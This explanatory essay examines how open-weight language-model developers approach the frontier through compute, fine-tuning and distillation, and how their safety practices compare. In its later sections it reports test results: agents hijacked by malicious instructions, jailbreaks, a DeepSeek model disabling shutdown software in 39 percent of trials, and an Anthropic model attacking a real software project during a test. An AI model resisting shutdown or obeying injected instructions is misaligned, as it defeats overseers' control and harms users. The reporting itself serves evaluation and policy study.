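Checking a model can also take more compute than building one. Chalumeau and colleagues used more than 6,000 hours on H100s to generate forecasts for part of their cyclone study, at least 45 times the GPU hours that Keisler needed to train his model. Their comparison of operational models still covered only 41 storms from a single year, too few to conclude much about the strongest ones.

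## How followers reach near-frontier capability in language models

Keisler needed only one processor to match a national weather service on coarse measures of accuracy. Nobody has done anything similar with language models. The open-weight models nearest the frontier are three to ten months behind it, depending on the test. They come from companies that train models with a trillion parameters or more. These companies have less compute than the leaders and make up part of the difference by using methods, parameters and outputs from other developers.

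### How far behind the followers are

The usual way to measure the lag is to find when a closed model first did as well as the best open-weight model. Epoch AI does this with an index that combines many tests into one score, and its *Open-weight models* gives a separate result for cyber skills, such as finding and exploiting software flaws. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used a different general index. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers only cyber skills, while CAISI, the US government's centre for AI standards, tested both cyber and general capability. An analysis posted on an online forum in 2026 compared results on 17 tests, eight of which have questions that are not public.

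| What the tests cover | Measured by | Date | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General capability | Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| General capability | CAISI | July 2026 | 6 months |
| General capability | Raschka | 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| Cyber skills | AISI | July 2026 | 4–7 months |
| Cyber skills | Epoch AI | October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Nine public tests | forum analysis | 2026 | 4–6 months |
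| Eight private tests | forum analysis | 2026 | 8–10 months |

Estimates of the lag vary partly because of how catching up is defined. Epoch AI counted an open-weight model as having caught up with a closed one if it scored higher in at least 5 percent of resampled versions of the test data. Requiring a higher score outright would raise the average lag from four months to six.

Raschka's figure depends on the day it is measured. On 4 November, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released the parameters of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. By 3 December, the lag had grown to 93 days because no better open-weight model had appeared. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind on the same index.

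Private tests probably show larger lags than public ones because developers can tune a model to public tests, or fail to remove the questions from its training data. Part of the difference may also come from faulty hosting, which can lower the scores of Chinese models because testers often run them through outside companies to keep the questions secret. Even so, the private results are the better guide to how a model handles unfamiliar work.

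The choice of tests can even change which model ranks higher. Kimi K3, an earlier Moonshot model, was 95 days behind the frontier on Raschka's index when it was released. It may score higher than Claude Fable 5 on a set of tests chosen by Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, but they still preferred Fable for their own daily work.

Researchers also disagree about whether the gap is shrinking. Cloutier and colleagues found that open-weight models took 8.5 months to match o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, but only 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5, which they regard as the start of the next era. AISI found that the gap in cyber skills had narrowed since 2025. In the forum analysis, however, the gap was smallest in January 2025 and has grown since, and Epoch AI's average rose from three months to four. Cloutier and colleagues timed a few landmark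 models chosen by judgment, so their result is weaker evidence about the typical lag.

Delays before release can hide part of the lag. According to Cloutier and colleagues, OpenAI waited 218 days after training GPT-4 to release it. They assume that Anthropic finished training its Mythos model in mid-February 2026, which would be 114 days before it released Fable 5. If Anthropic took equally long to release Fable 5.1, and Moonshot released K3.1 Pro as soon as it was ready, the lag was almost seven months rather than 93 days. Moonshot presumably needed some time for testing too, which would make the true figure smaller.

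The formula linking lag to budget implies that, with tenfold annual progress, a follower three months behind needs about 40 percent of the leader's budget, while one nine months behind needs only about 7 percent.

### Companies with money and experience

Diogenes's *Kimi K3* reports that the model has 2.78 trillion parameters and uses about 104 billion of them for each token. Storing the parameters at half a byte each takes about 1.4 terabytes, the memory of ten H200 chips. Renting those chips cost $54 an hour at Nebius's October price, which covers only running the finished model.

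The developers are not small projects of the kind Bostrom worried about. Amazon is one of the world's richest companies, Moonshot has Alibaba among its investors, and DeepSeek grew out of a successful hedge fund. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, has existed since 2019. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026) traces Z.ai's GLM models to a Tsinghua University group that released the first one in March 2021, well before ChatGPT, and suggests that the simplest explanation for the company's results is that it is very good at its work. Z.ai's engineering knowledge may be close to that of the leading developers.

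But the Chinese companies are much poorer in compute. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as Zhipu and another Chinese developer, MiniMax, combined. The difference also appears in Epoch AI's estimates for individual models:

| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Score on Epoch AI's index |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
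| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 133 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148 |

Less than six months after GPT-5, Moonshot's K2.5 scored within two points of it, a difference smaller than the uncertainty in the scores, with about 11 times less compute. If the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold each year, that would explain a saving of about threefold over that time, leaving a factor of almost four unexplained. Epoch AI calls its estimate of GPT-5's compute speculative, so some of that factor may be error. Moonshot may also have tuned K2.5 more closely to the tests. The rest would have to come from unusually good engineering or from help that the formula leaves out.

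### Learning from published methods

Followers can gain engineering knowledge from published methods. Moonshot's Kimi K2, for example, closely followed the design DeepSeek described for V3, though Moonshot trained its own parameters. Followers can also learn from former employees of leading companies, or from gossip.

Followers can sometimes reproduce a capability after learning little more than that it is possible. OpenAI disclosed little about how it had trained o1, but several other developers had reasoning models within months, some trained with several times less compute. Once they knew the approach worked, they had good reason to put effort into figuring it out.

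Epoch AI doubts that copying methods can make up for a tenfold gap in compute. Leaders also benefit from reading their rivals' papers. A follower that understood a new method on the day of its release would still need perhaps three months for a training run, during which the leader would improve further. MiniMax and Zhipu use much more compute for experiments than for their final training runs.

Those experiments suggest that followers learn much of their engineering from their own work. A paper may describe a method but leave out the failed attempts and the settings that make it work at a different size. The follower has to discover these itself, so a company that has caught up this way probably understands the method about as well as its inventor.

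### Modifying a downloaded model

A downloaded model passes on none of the knowledge that went into it, but its new owner can adapt it by fine-tuning, which means training it further on a small set of examples. Fine-tuning doesn't have to change every parameter. In low-rank adaptation, which Hu and colleagues at Microsoft introduced in 2021, the original numbers stay fixed and training adjusts only a small addition to them:

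new parameters = W + B × A.

If W is a 4,096 by 4,096 grid, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. A 4,096 by 16 grid B and a 16 by 4,096 grid A together hold 131,072, less than 1 percent as many. Multiplying B by A still gives a correction for every number in W. Training B and A instead of W takes less memory, and ready-made software can do it.

In early 2025, Muennighoff and colleagues at Stanford and other institutions showed that a useful change to a model can take very little compute. They fine-tuned an Alibaba model with 32 billion parameters on 1,000 questions, with worked solutions from a Google model. Training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, which would cost about $19 at the average rental price in October 2026. The resulting model, s1, beat o1-preview on two sets of competition mathematics problems but scored well below it on graduate-level science questions. Almost all of s1's ability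 came from the much larger training run that Alibaba had already paid for.

The claim that cheap compute shifts frontier AI toward developers who understand their systems less fits people who fine-tune open-weight models better than it fits Moonshot or Z.ai. Someone with little engineering knowledge can follow a fine-tuning recipe and have a capable system a few months after the frontier reached that level. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from Z.ai, turned Firefox's published security fixes into working attacks before users had received the update, at about $1,000 for each of six releases. Fine-tuning can also remove a model's training to refuse harmful requests, often easily, according to AISI. But these users don't advance the frontier, and they have the model because its developer released the weights, not because chips got cheaper.

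Large developers also build on existing models. Z.ai kept the base model of GLM-5.2 for GLM-5.3 and attributes all of the gains to post-training, according to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026). AI Proem's *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs* repeats a broader claim from unnamed people that DeepSeek supplies China with a near-frontier base model and other companies close the remaining gap by post-training it. This claim is hearsay, and it does not describe Kimi K2, which uses DeepSeek's design but not its parameters.

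### How distillation works

In distillation, researchers call the model being trained the student and the model it imitates the teacher. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean gave the method its standard form in 2015. A language model gives each possible next token *i* a score z_i and converts the scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i ÷ T) ÷ sum over all tokens *j* of exp(z_j ÷ T).

*T* is called the temperature. Raising it makes the probabilities more equal, so the less likely tokens have more influence on training. The student then learns by reducing

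loss = −sum over all tokens *i* of p_i(teacher) × log p_i(student).

For example, after the words "The nurse picked up the", a teacher might give "phone" a probability of 60 percent, "chart" 30 percent and "baby" 10 percent. Ordinary text contains only the word that came next, so a student would need many similar sentences to learn that all three are plausible, while the teacher's probabilities provide this information in a single example.

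Developers first used distillation mainly to make models cheaper to run. DistilBERT, which Hugging Face released in 2019, had 40 percent fewer parameters than its teacher, Google's BERT, and ran 60 percent faster. It kept 97 percent of BERT's performance on a set of language tests.

Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) explains that a company distilling its own model, or an open-weight model whose licence allows it, can use the teacher's probabilities and even its internal activity. A customer of a closed model usually gets only the text. The loss then reduces to −log p for each token the teacher chose, where p is the probability the student gives that token, as in ordinary training on text. Epoch AI considers "distillation" an inaccurate name for training on the teacher's text alone, but most people use it.

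Training on a stronger model's text still helps a lot. Epoch AI roughly estimates that it can reduce the compute a follower needs severalfold, though probably not tenfold. When developers distilled DeepSeek-R1 into smaller Alibaba models, the reduction was severalfold on a science test and more than a hundredfold on a mathematics test. This gap suggests that a single test is a poor guide to general ability. Small models trained this way also lose much of the stronger model's ability. R1 solved 80 percent of the problems on AIME, an American mathematics contest, while a distilled model with 32 billion parameters solved 73 percent and one with 1.5 billion solved 29 percent.

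Distillation lets a follower copy a model's behavior without learning how its developer trained it. The follower needs no domain theory and learns very little about the teacher model's internal workings, but it does need its own engineering knowledge. Epoch AI cites researcher Nathan Lambert's point that a model with broad reasoning skills usually also needs large-scale reinforcement learning, in which it learns by trial and error. Imitating another model's answers doesn't provide the software or practice problems for that training.

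### The dispute over distilling rivals' models

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect answers from its Claude models. It counted more than 13 million exchanges by MiniMax, 3.4 million by Moonshot and 150,000 by DeepSeek. Anthropic says the companies broke its terms of service and its ban on use from China. It doesn't object to distillation itself, and notes that leading developers routinely distil their own models. None of the three companies had responded publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*.

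The US government then took up the accusation. In July, the White House technology official Michael Kratsios alleged that Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable 5 to build Kimi K3 (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). In September, three US security agencies named six Chinese companies and called distillation the "critical core" of their development strategy (SecureWorld, 2026, *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models*). At the end of that month, OpenAI also accused Moonshot of distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

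China's Ministry of Commerce responded on behalf of the companies in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026). The spokesperson said the accusations had no evidence or legal basis and amounted to a double standard, because many American companies had distilled Chinese models. The spokesperson also argued that Chinese models had followed American ones too quickly to be the product of distillation.

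DeepSeek responded to an earlier accusation from OpenAI in material published with its R1 paper in *Nature* in September 2025. It denied deliberately training on OpenAI's outputs, but acknowledged that web pages in V3's training data contained answers from OpenAI's models.

The ministry's argument about timing has some force for Kimi K3. Moonshot released K3 only 37 days after Fable 5, too little time to build a model of that size from Fable's answers. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that many people doubted distillation could account for K3's abilities. But 37 days may be enough to add Fable's answers during post-training, and Moonshot could have collected answers from older Claude models before that. Anthropic says that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

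The amount of text also matters. Epoch AI estimates that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1, and that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens from Claude. If all three companies' exchanges with Claude were equally long, Moonshot obtained about 26 billion tokens and DeepSeek only about 1.2 billion. On these figures, distillation could have contributed substantially to MiniMax's and Moonshot's models, but the evidence for a large contribution to DeepSeek's is much weaker. Outsiders cannot check the exchange counts, which come from Anthropic. Anthropic competes with all three companies and supports restricting chip sales to China.

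### What DeepSeek's models cost

DeepSeek-V3 became famous for a low price. Its technical report, from December 2024, gives the cost of training as 2.788 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips at an assumed rent of $2 an hour:

2.788 million × $2 = $5.576 million.

A rough check suggests the figure is plausible. V3 used 37 billion parameters for each of 14.8 trillion training tokens, and training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so the total was about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Each chip would have averaged about 3.3 × 10^14 operations a second, a third of an H100's top speed. Turning V3 into the reasoning model R1 cost another $294,000, according to the *Nature* paper.

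Neither figure is the full cost of catching up with OpenAI, though many people read them that way. The R1 figure leaves out the cost of V3, the model that DeepSeek turned into a reasoning model. The V3 figure covers only the final run and, according to the report, excludes earlier research and experiments. It also leaves out salaries and assumes the chips were rented, although DeepSeek had its own cluster of 2,048. At perhaps $30,000 each, the chips alone would have cost about $60 million. A newcomer with $6 million could therefore have paid for V3's final run, but not for the work that made it succeed.

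R1 still took less compute to train than o1. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10^24 FLOP and guesses that o1 took ten times as much.

### What scarce compute taught DeepSeek

US export rules had limited which chips DeepSeek could buy. Nvidia designed the H800 for the Chinese market, and it moves data between chips at less than half the H100's speed. DeepSeek's engineers set aside 20 of each chip's 132 processing units to handle communication, and scheduled the work so that data moved while the other units calculated. They also did most of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which take half the memory of the usual 16-bit ones.

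Other inventions reduced the computation and memory that a model needs. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, arranged mostly in small groups called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. This design is older than DeepSeek, but the company found better ways to divide the experts and spread the work evenly among them. Another method, multi-head latent attention, compresses the data that a model stores about every earlier token. In DeepSeek-V2, it helped reduce this data by 93 percent compared with the company's previous model.

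For reinforcement learning, DeepSeek devised group relative policy optimization. The standard method trains a second network, often as large as the model itself, to estimate how good an answer is likely to be. DeepSeek instead had the model answer the same question several times and compared the answers:

advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) ÷ standard deviation of the rewards.

If two of four answers are right and earn a reward of 1, and the others earn 0, the average and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the right answers get an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1. Training then makes answers like the right ones more likely, and the developer doesn't have to train a second network.

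Just Security cites the distillation campaigns to argue that China's apparent efficiency gains did not rest on engineering alone. Distillation may have contributed to the models' abilities, but a rival model's answers don't show how to schedule work across slow connections or compress a model's memory. DeepSeek must have learned these techniques from published research and its own experiments.

DeepSeek was short of compute and learned more about efficient training, so a follower isn't necessarily the developer with less engineering knowledge. Its case also supports the idea that compute can replace such knowledge, because with more and faster chips DeepSeek would have had less reason to work on efficiency.

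DeepSeek's success is weak evidence that a shortage of compute generally leads to innovation, since companies that were short of compute and invented nothing attract little notice. Epoch AI expects developers with the most compute to innovate at least as fast as those with less, because they can run more experiments and pay more for talent. A junior researcher earns around $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Google and OpenAI, which both have large amounts of compute, developed the transformer, scaling laws for language models and the first reasoning models. DeepSeek also published its methods, so later followers, including Moonshot, could use them without having faced the same shortage.

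## What language-model developers know and what safety work they do

The last link in the claim is that developers who understand their systems less do less to make them safe. Evidence from language-model developers gives this some support. Anthropic, which has put unusual effort into explaining how its models work, got the best overall grade for safety practice in a July 2026 comparison of nine companies, though it was only a C+. One of the developers with the most compute got a failing grade. The companies also differ in country, revenue, legal duties and release policy, and any of these could explain the grades. Understanding here means knowledge of the trained model, because all nine companies have the engineering knowledge to train large language models and none has a settled domain theory of intelligence.

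### What the laboratories can explain

In April 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that nobody could say precisely why a model that summarizes a document chooses certain words or occasionally makes a mistake. He compared training a model to growing a plant. The grower controls the water, light and trellis but can't predict the plant's exact shape or easily explain it afterwards.

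Most neurons, the small units that make up a network, respond to unrelated words and ideas, because a network represents more concepts than it has neurons. Researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere addressed this with sparse autoencoders, additional networks that learn to rebuild a model's internal activity from a few components at a time. Many of these components, called features, match ideas that people recognize, such as hesitation.

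Anthropic found more than 30 million features in one medium-sized model, Claude 3 Sonnet. Amodei thought even a small model might contain a billion concepts, so those features were perhaps 3 percent of the total. When the researchers strengthened the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations. This is better evidence than the probes used on AlphaZero provided, because it shows the feature affects what the model does.

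The researchers had also begun to trace circuits, which are chains of features that lead from a question to an answer. For example, when the model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, its features for Dallas, Texas and Austin activate in turn. The researchers had found only a small number of circuits, all by hand, and Amodei expected a model to have millions.

In one exercise, a team deliberately trained a fault into a model and other teams tried to find it. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools, but the exercise doesn't show that the tools were necessary. Unlike a developer checking a new model, the teams also knew there was a fault to find.

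Anthropic aimed for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Amodei's forecast was more cautious. He would bet strongly on a reliable way to diagnose even very advanced models within five to ten years, but he worried that this might be too late.

By September 2026 Amodei was more worried. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. Left unchecked, he warned, this "could outrun our ability to understand and control these systems." Anthropic may therefore know more about its models each year and still understand them less relative to what they can do. Nobody has a good measure of that gap, so Amodei's warning is an informed insider's judgment.

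The other leading laboratories do similar research, and some of the work that explained AlphaZero's play came from Google DeepMind. In 2025, Amodei said that Google DeepMind and OpenAI had some interpretability efforts and urged them to spend more. He was describing competitors and did not say how many researchers or papers they had.

### What has decided releases

Public cases in which a developer withheld a model because of what researchers found in its internal workings are hard to find. The best-known release decisions of 2026 depended on what models could do. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Mythos found thousands of unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers and wrote working attacks on them, some for less than $50 a run. According to the index, companies themselves judged such systems too dangerous to release without strong restrictions.

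In June, Anthropic released Fable 5, a successor with safeguards, and the US Commerce Department ordered it suspended within days on national security grounds. A developer can test how well a model hacks without knowing how the model does it.

Interpretability may still have affected releases in less visible ways, for example by helping engineers find and fix a fault before launch. Outsiders would know about this only if the company told them. Anthropic publishes hundreds of pages about its models, but Amodei admits that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

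### How the Safety Index grades developers

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, publishes its Safety Index twice a year. The July 2026 edition covers 37 indicators in six areas:

- assessment of risks
- current harms
- safety frameworks
- existential safety, meaning plans for controlling systems that match or exceed human abilities
- governance and accountability
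- information sharing

The institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June from public sources and a survey of the companies. Seven outside experts then graded the areas they knew about, each deciding how much weight to give every indicator. The institute averaged the experts' grades in each area, then averaged the six areas, with an A worth 4 points and an F worth 0.

The compute column in the table is a rough ranking, because developers rarely disclose their spending. The interpretability column is also rough and relies on Amodei's description and the reviewers' comments.

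| Developer | Country | Compute | Interpretability research | Grade | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | US | very large | central since 2021 | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | US | very large | some | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | US/UK | very large | some | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | US | very large | little noted | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | China | much smaller | little noted | D− | 0.88 |
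| Alibaba Cloud | China | large | little noted | D− | 0.87 |
| xAI | US | very large | little noted | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | China | much smaller | little noted | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | France | much smaller | little noted | F | 0.33 |

The three developers with established interpretability research have the three best grades. The grading method alone doesn't explain this, because published safety research, including interpretability, is one of four indicators in one of the six areas. With equal weights, it would make up about a twenty-fourth of the total grade, and raising it from an F to an A would add 0.17 points.

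But the three leaders did badly on existential safety, the area closest to understanding. Anthropic and OpenAI got a D+, Google DeepMind a D and everyone else an F. The reviewers said the three scored above the rest only because of their research record and their support for outside researchers, and found that none had an explicit strategy for controlling far more capable systems.

The index also rewards openness, which is part of safety practice but not the same as preventing harm. The institute acknowledges that it often can't tell whether a company does little safety work or just discloses little of it. Only five companies answered its survey, and they have the five highest scores. They may be more careful, or they may have given the reviewers more to credit. One indicator is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit developing superintelligence, which measures agreement with a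 policy as well as caution.

### Government tests of Chinese models

CAISI, the US centre for AI standards, has itself tested how models respond to attacks and harmful requests, so its results depend less on what companies publish. In September 2025, it compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as those built on American frontier models to obey malicious instructions meant to divert them from a user's task. In simulations, the hijacked agents sent fraudulent emails and gave away passwords.

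The testers also tried a common jailbreak, a way of wording requests to get around a model's safety training. DeepSeek's most secure model then responded to 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

Differences this large are unlikely to be accidents of the test, but CAISI has a stake in the results. It belongs to the Commerce Department, whose secretary announced them by saying "American AI dominates." The Office of Senator Budd (2026) later cited a newspaper report that the White House had reined in the testing unit.

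AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reports that Fangcun AI, a Beijing safety organization that took no money from DeepSeek, also found weaknesses in DeepSeek V4.1 Flash when it ran 34 tests on the model. The model did better than earlier V4 versions in several tests, including one on blackmail.

After a warning that it was about to be shut down, DeepSeek's model disabled the shutdown software in 39 percent of trials. That fell to 2 percent when it was explicitly told to allow the shutdown. Fangcun cautioned that the model often seemed to recognize that it was being tested. The article reports no American model's results on the same tests, so it doesn't show whether DeepSeek's model does worse than American ones.

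CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found the model harder to attack than other Chinese open-weight models. None of the 31 publicly known hijacking attacks succeeded. The model also refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests, and jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. But in ten longer tasks that were not framed as openly malicious, it never refused to develop attacks on software. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did, though less often than other Chinese models.

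DeepSeek and Z.ai are both Chinese companies with much less compute than the leading developers, and both release their models' parameters. Something else must explain why Z.ai's safeguards held up better. The Safety Index's reviewers gave Z.ai some credit for having a dedicated safety team. There is little evidence that Z.ai knows more than DeepSeek about how its models work.

Moonshot, which the Safety Index doesn't grade, did poorly on safeguards. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3's safeguards never stopped it from attempting an offensive task. But K3 was less capable of carrying out these tasks than the top American models. On 41 tasks based on known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, it scored 32 percent, while they averaged 76.2 percent (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability*).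 K3 never achieved the most serious kind of attack, which lets the attacker run any program, while the strongest models did so in an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

K3 did better in a simulated company network with 32 steps between the attacker's first access and the goal. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the most capable American models did so in six or seven. The network had no active defenders, so the test doesn't show that K3 could break into a well-protected company.

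For these comparisons, the testers switched off the American companies' filters to measure the models' full capabilities. The public gets those models with the filters on, so an attacker might prefer K3 even though it is weaker. Anyone can also download K3 and remove its refusals.

CAISI's other evaluations contain less information about safety practice. Its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro (CAISI, 2026) covers capability and cost, but it does show a problem with relying on developers' own reports. On the tests DeepSeek selected, V4 looked about as capable as American models released two months earlier, but on CAISI's tests it matched one released eight months earlier.

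### Country, money and release policy

The five American companies are almost certainly also the five with the most compute. They average 1.78 points in the Safety Index and the other four average 0.64, so compute and country would explain the difference equally well. But scores among the American companies range from 2.66 to 0.65, a much wider gap than the one between the two averages.

xAI is the clearest case of a rich developer with a poor grade. It has enough compute to train frontier models, but the reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team. They also criticized it over reports that its Grok model had produced large numbers of sexual images of real people, including minors. A developer doesn't need to understand a network's internal workings to test for that or block it. This looks more like carelessness than ignorance.

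Changes over time are also evidence against compute as the main explanation. In the six months before the July edition, xAI fell from fourth to seventh, though it presumably had no less compute than before, and Meta rose from sixth to fourth.

A developer's country alone doesn't explain the grades. The lowest went to a French company, and an American company scored below two of the three Chinese ones. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned in November that Chinese models can differ in behaviour and security in ways that ordinary tests may miss, which may be true of particular models.

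A developer's country matters partly because laws differ. The index's reviewers thought the Chinese companies' ratings largely reflected Chinese regulation rather than their own initiative. Local rules may also strongly affect a model's answers. CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26 percent of Communist Party talking points when asked in Chinese, but only 7 percent in English. Chinese law requires developers to control political content, so they probably put effort into it, but the difference could also come from the Chinese text in the training data.

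European law hasn't had the same visible effect on Mistral. The EU regulates AI more than most governments do, but Mistral, its leading developer, finished last and has not published a safety framework.

Money may matter more than compute, because safety work needs staff. Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees to alignment (trying to make a model act as its developer intends) and related work in November, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). Even at a junior salary of $350,000, 100 people would cost $35 million a year, a third of Z.ai's 2025 revenue of $105 million. At $150,000 each, roughly a DeepSeek salary, they would still cost a seventh of it. xAI and Meta can't use lack of money as an excuse for doing less safety work.

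Release policy explains part of the difference in safeguards. Once a company has released a model's parameters, it can filter requests and close accounts only on its own service. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers but tested the American models with the filters that ordinary customers encounter. The comparison is a fair measure of how easily someone could misuse each model, but a weaker measure of how well each company trained its model to refuse.

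Specialized biological models show a similar pattern. Most are openly released, and few have safeguards. Openness also helps outside researchers, who can study a released model in ways they can't study a closed one.

### Duties that begin at a compute threshold

Compute can also affect safety practice through the law, even when what developers know stays the same. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 FLOP. Its developer must then assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing a systemic risk.

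California's SB 53, signed in 2025, covers models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Its main duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only to developers of these models whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million. The Safety Index lists New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as other state laws in force or about to be.

A fixed threshold treats efficient training as if it made a model less dangerous. The table applies both thresholds to Epoch AI's compute estimates.

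| Model | Capability score | Training compute (FLOP) | Above 10^25 (EU)? | Above 10^26 (California)? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 126 | 2.1 × 10^25 | yes | no |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 133 | 3.3 × 10^24 | no | no |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 150 | 6.6 × 10^25 | yes | no |
| Kimi K2.5 (2026) | 148 | 5.8 × 10^24 | no | no |

Kimi K2.5 is far more capable than GPT-4 but falls below the European threshold, which GPT-4 exceeds. If the speculative estimate for GPT-5 is right, even that model falls below California's threshold.

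Moonshot's larger K3 may be above the European threshold. By the same rough rule as for DeepSeek-V3, its training would reach 10^25 FLOP after

10^25 ÷ (6 × 104 billion) ≈ 16 trillion tokens.

DeepSeek-V3 was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so K3 could plausibly have used more than 16 trillion. It would need about 160 trillion to reach California's threshold.

The thresholds also cover less each year. If the compute needed for a fixed capability falls *r*-fold a year, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP today can be matched with 10^25 FLOP after

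log(10) ÷ log(r) years.

That is about two years with threefold progress, one year with tenfold progress and seven months with 50-fold progress.

Developers that fall below the laws' compute thresholds may still understand their systems. DeepSeek stayed below them partly through skilled engineering, and both DeepSeek and Moonshot may have benefited from other companies' models. A developer with poor methods and a lot of money, on the other hand, could cross a threshold with a weaker model and take on more duties. Such laws can therefore make safety practice follow compute even if compute is unrelated to understanding.

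Legal duties seem to change developers' behaviour. The Safety Index notes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated their safety frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. The other four companies had no frameworks. But the five with frameworks also have the most compute, so this doesn't show how much the law contributed.

### Frameworks and the promise to pause

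A safety framework sets out which dangerous abilities a developer will test for and what it will do if a model has them. The index's reviewers judged Anthropic's the most detailed. It has definitions, risk levels and outside reviews. Many of the frameworks lack numerical thresholds, and some leave it unclear who has the authority to stop a release. OpenAI's leadership can override its safety advisory group.

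No company had run trials to measure how much its flagship model would help a person cause serious harm. OpenAI completed some external testing only after it had used a model widely inside the company.

The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also dropped or softened pledges to pause unilaterally if a model approached a danger threshold. Some of the revised pledges depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes this as voluntary safety rules eroding before governments have replaced them.

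The four companies include all three that have established interpretability research. By the claim's reasoning, they should have made stronger commitments, because they knew more about their models than before and the models had become more dangerous, but competition appears to have mattered more.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced on 30 November that Anthropic had postponed pre-training its next model. The company had also paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved, and would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into stronger AI.

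Training is delayed by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its parameters, according to the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks very substantial, since leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

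This is good evidence that a developer near the frontier can give up some speed for safety, but weaker evidence that understanding was the reason. In September, Amodei said he worried that knowledge would fall behind capability, so he was emphasizing how much Anthropic didn't know. That fits Yudkowsky's point that ignorance is less dangerous when builders recognize it. A company that has studied its models closely may be better at recognizing its ignorance, but a company could also recognize it after a frightening test result.

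Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares rose on news of the delay, so the delay was not obviously expensive either. The company was, however, facing growing criticism from people who work on AI safety. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complained that Amodei asserts rather than argues that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

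### Failures at the best-informed laboratories

In July 2026, a model from Anthropic, the laboratory best known for explaining how its models work, attacked a real software project during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. A developer that knew less about its models might have had more failures or worse ones, so one incident can't show that Anthropic's knowledge was useless. Outside testers also find more failures in the models they test most.

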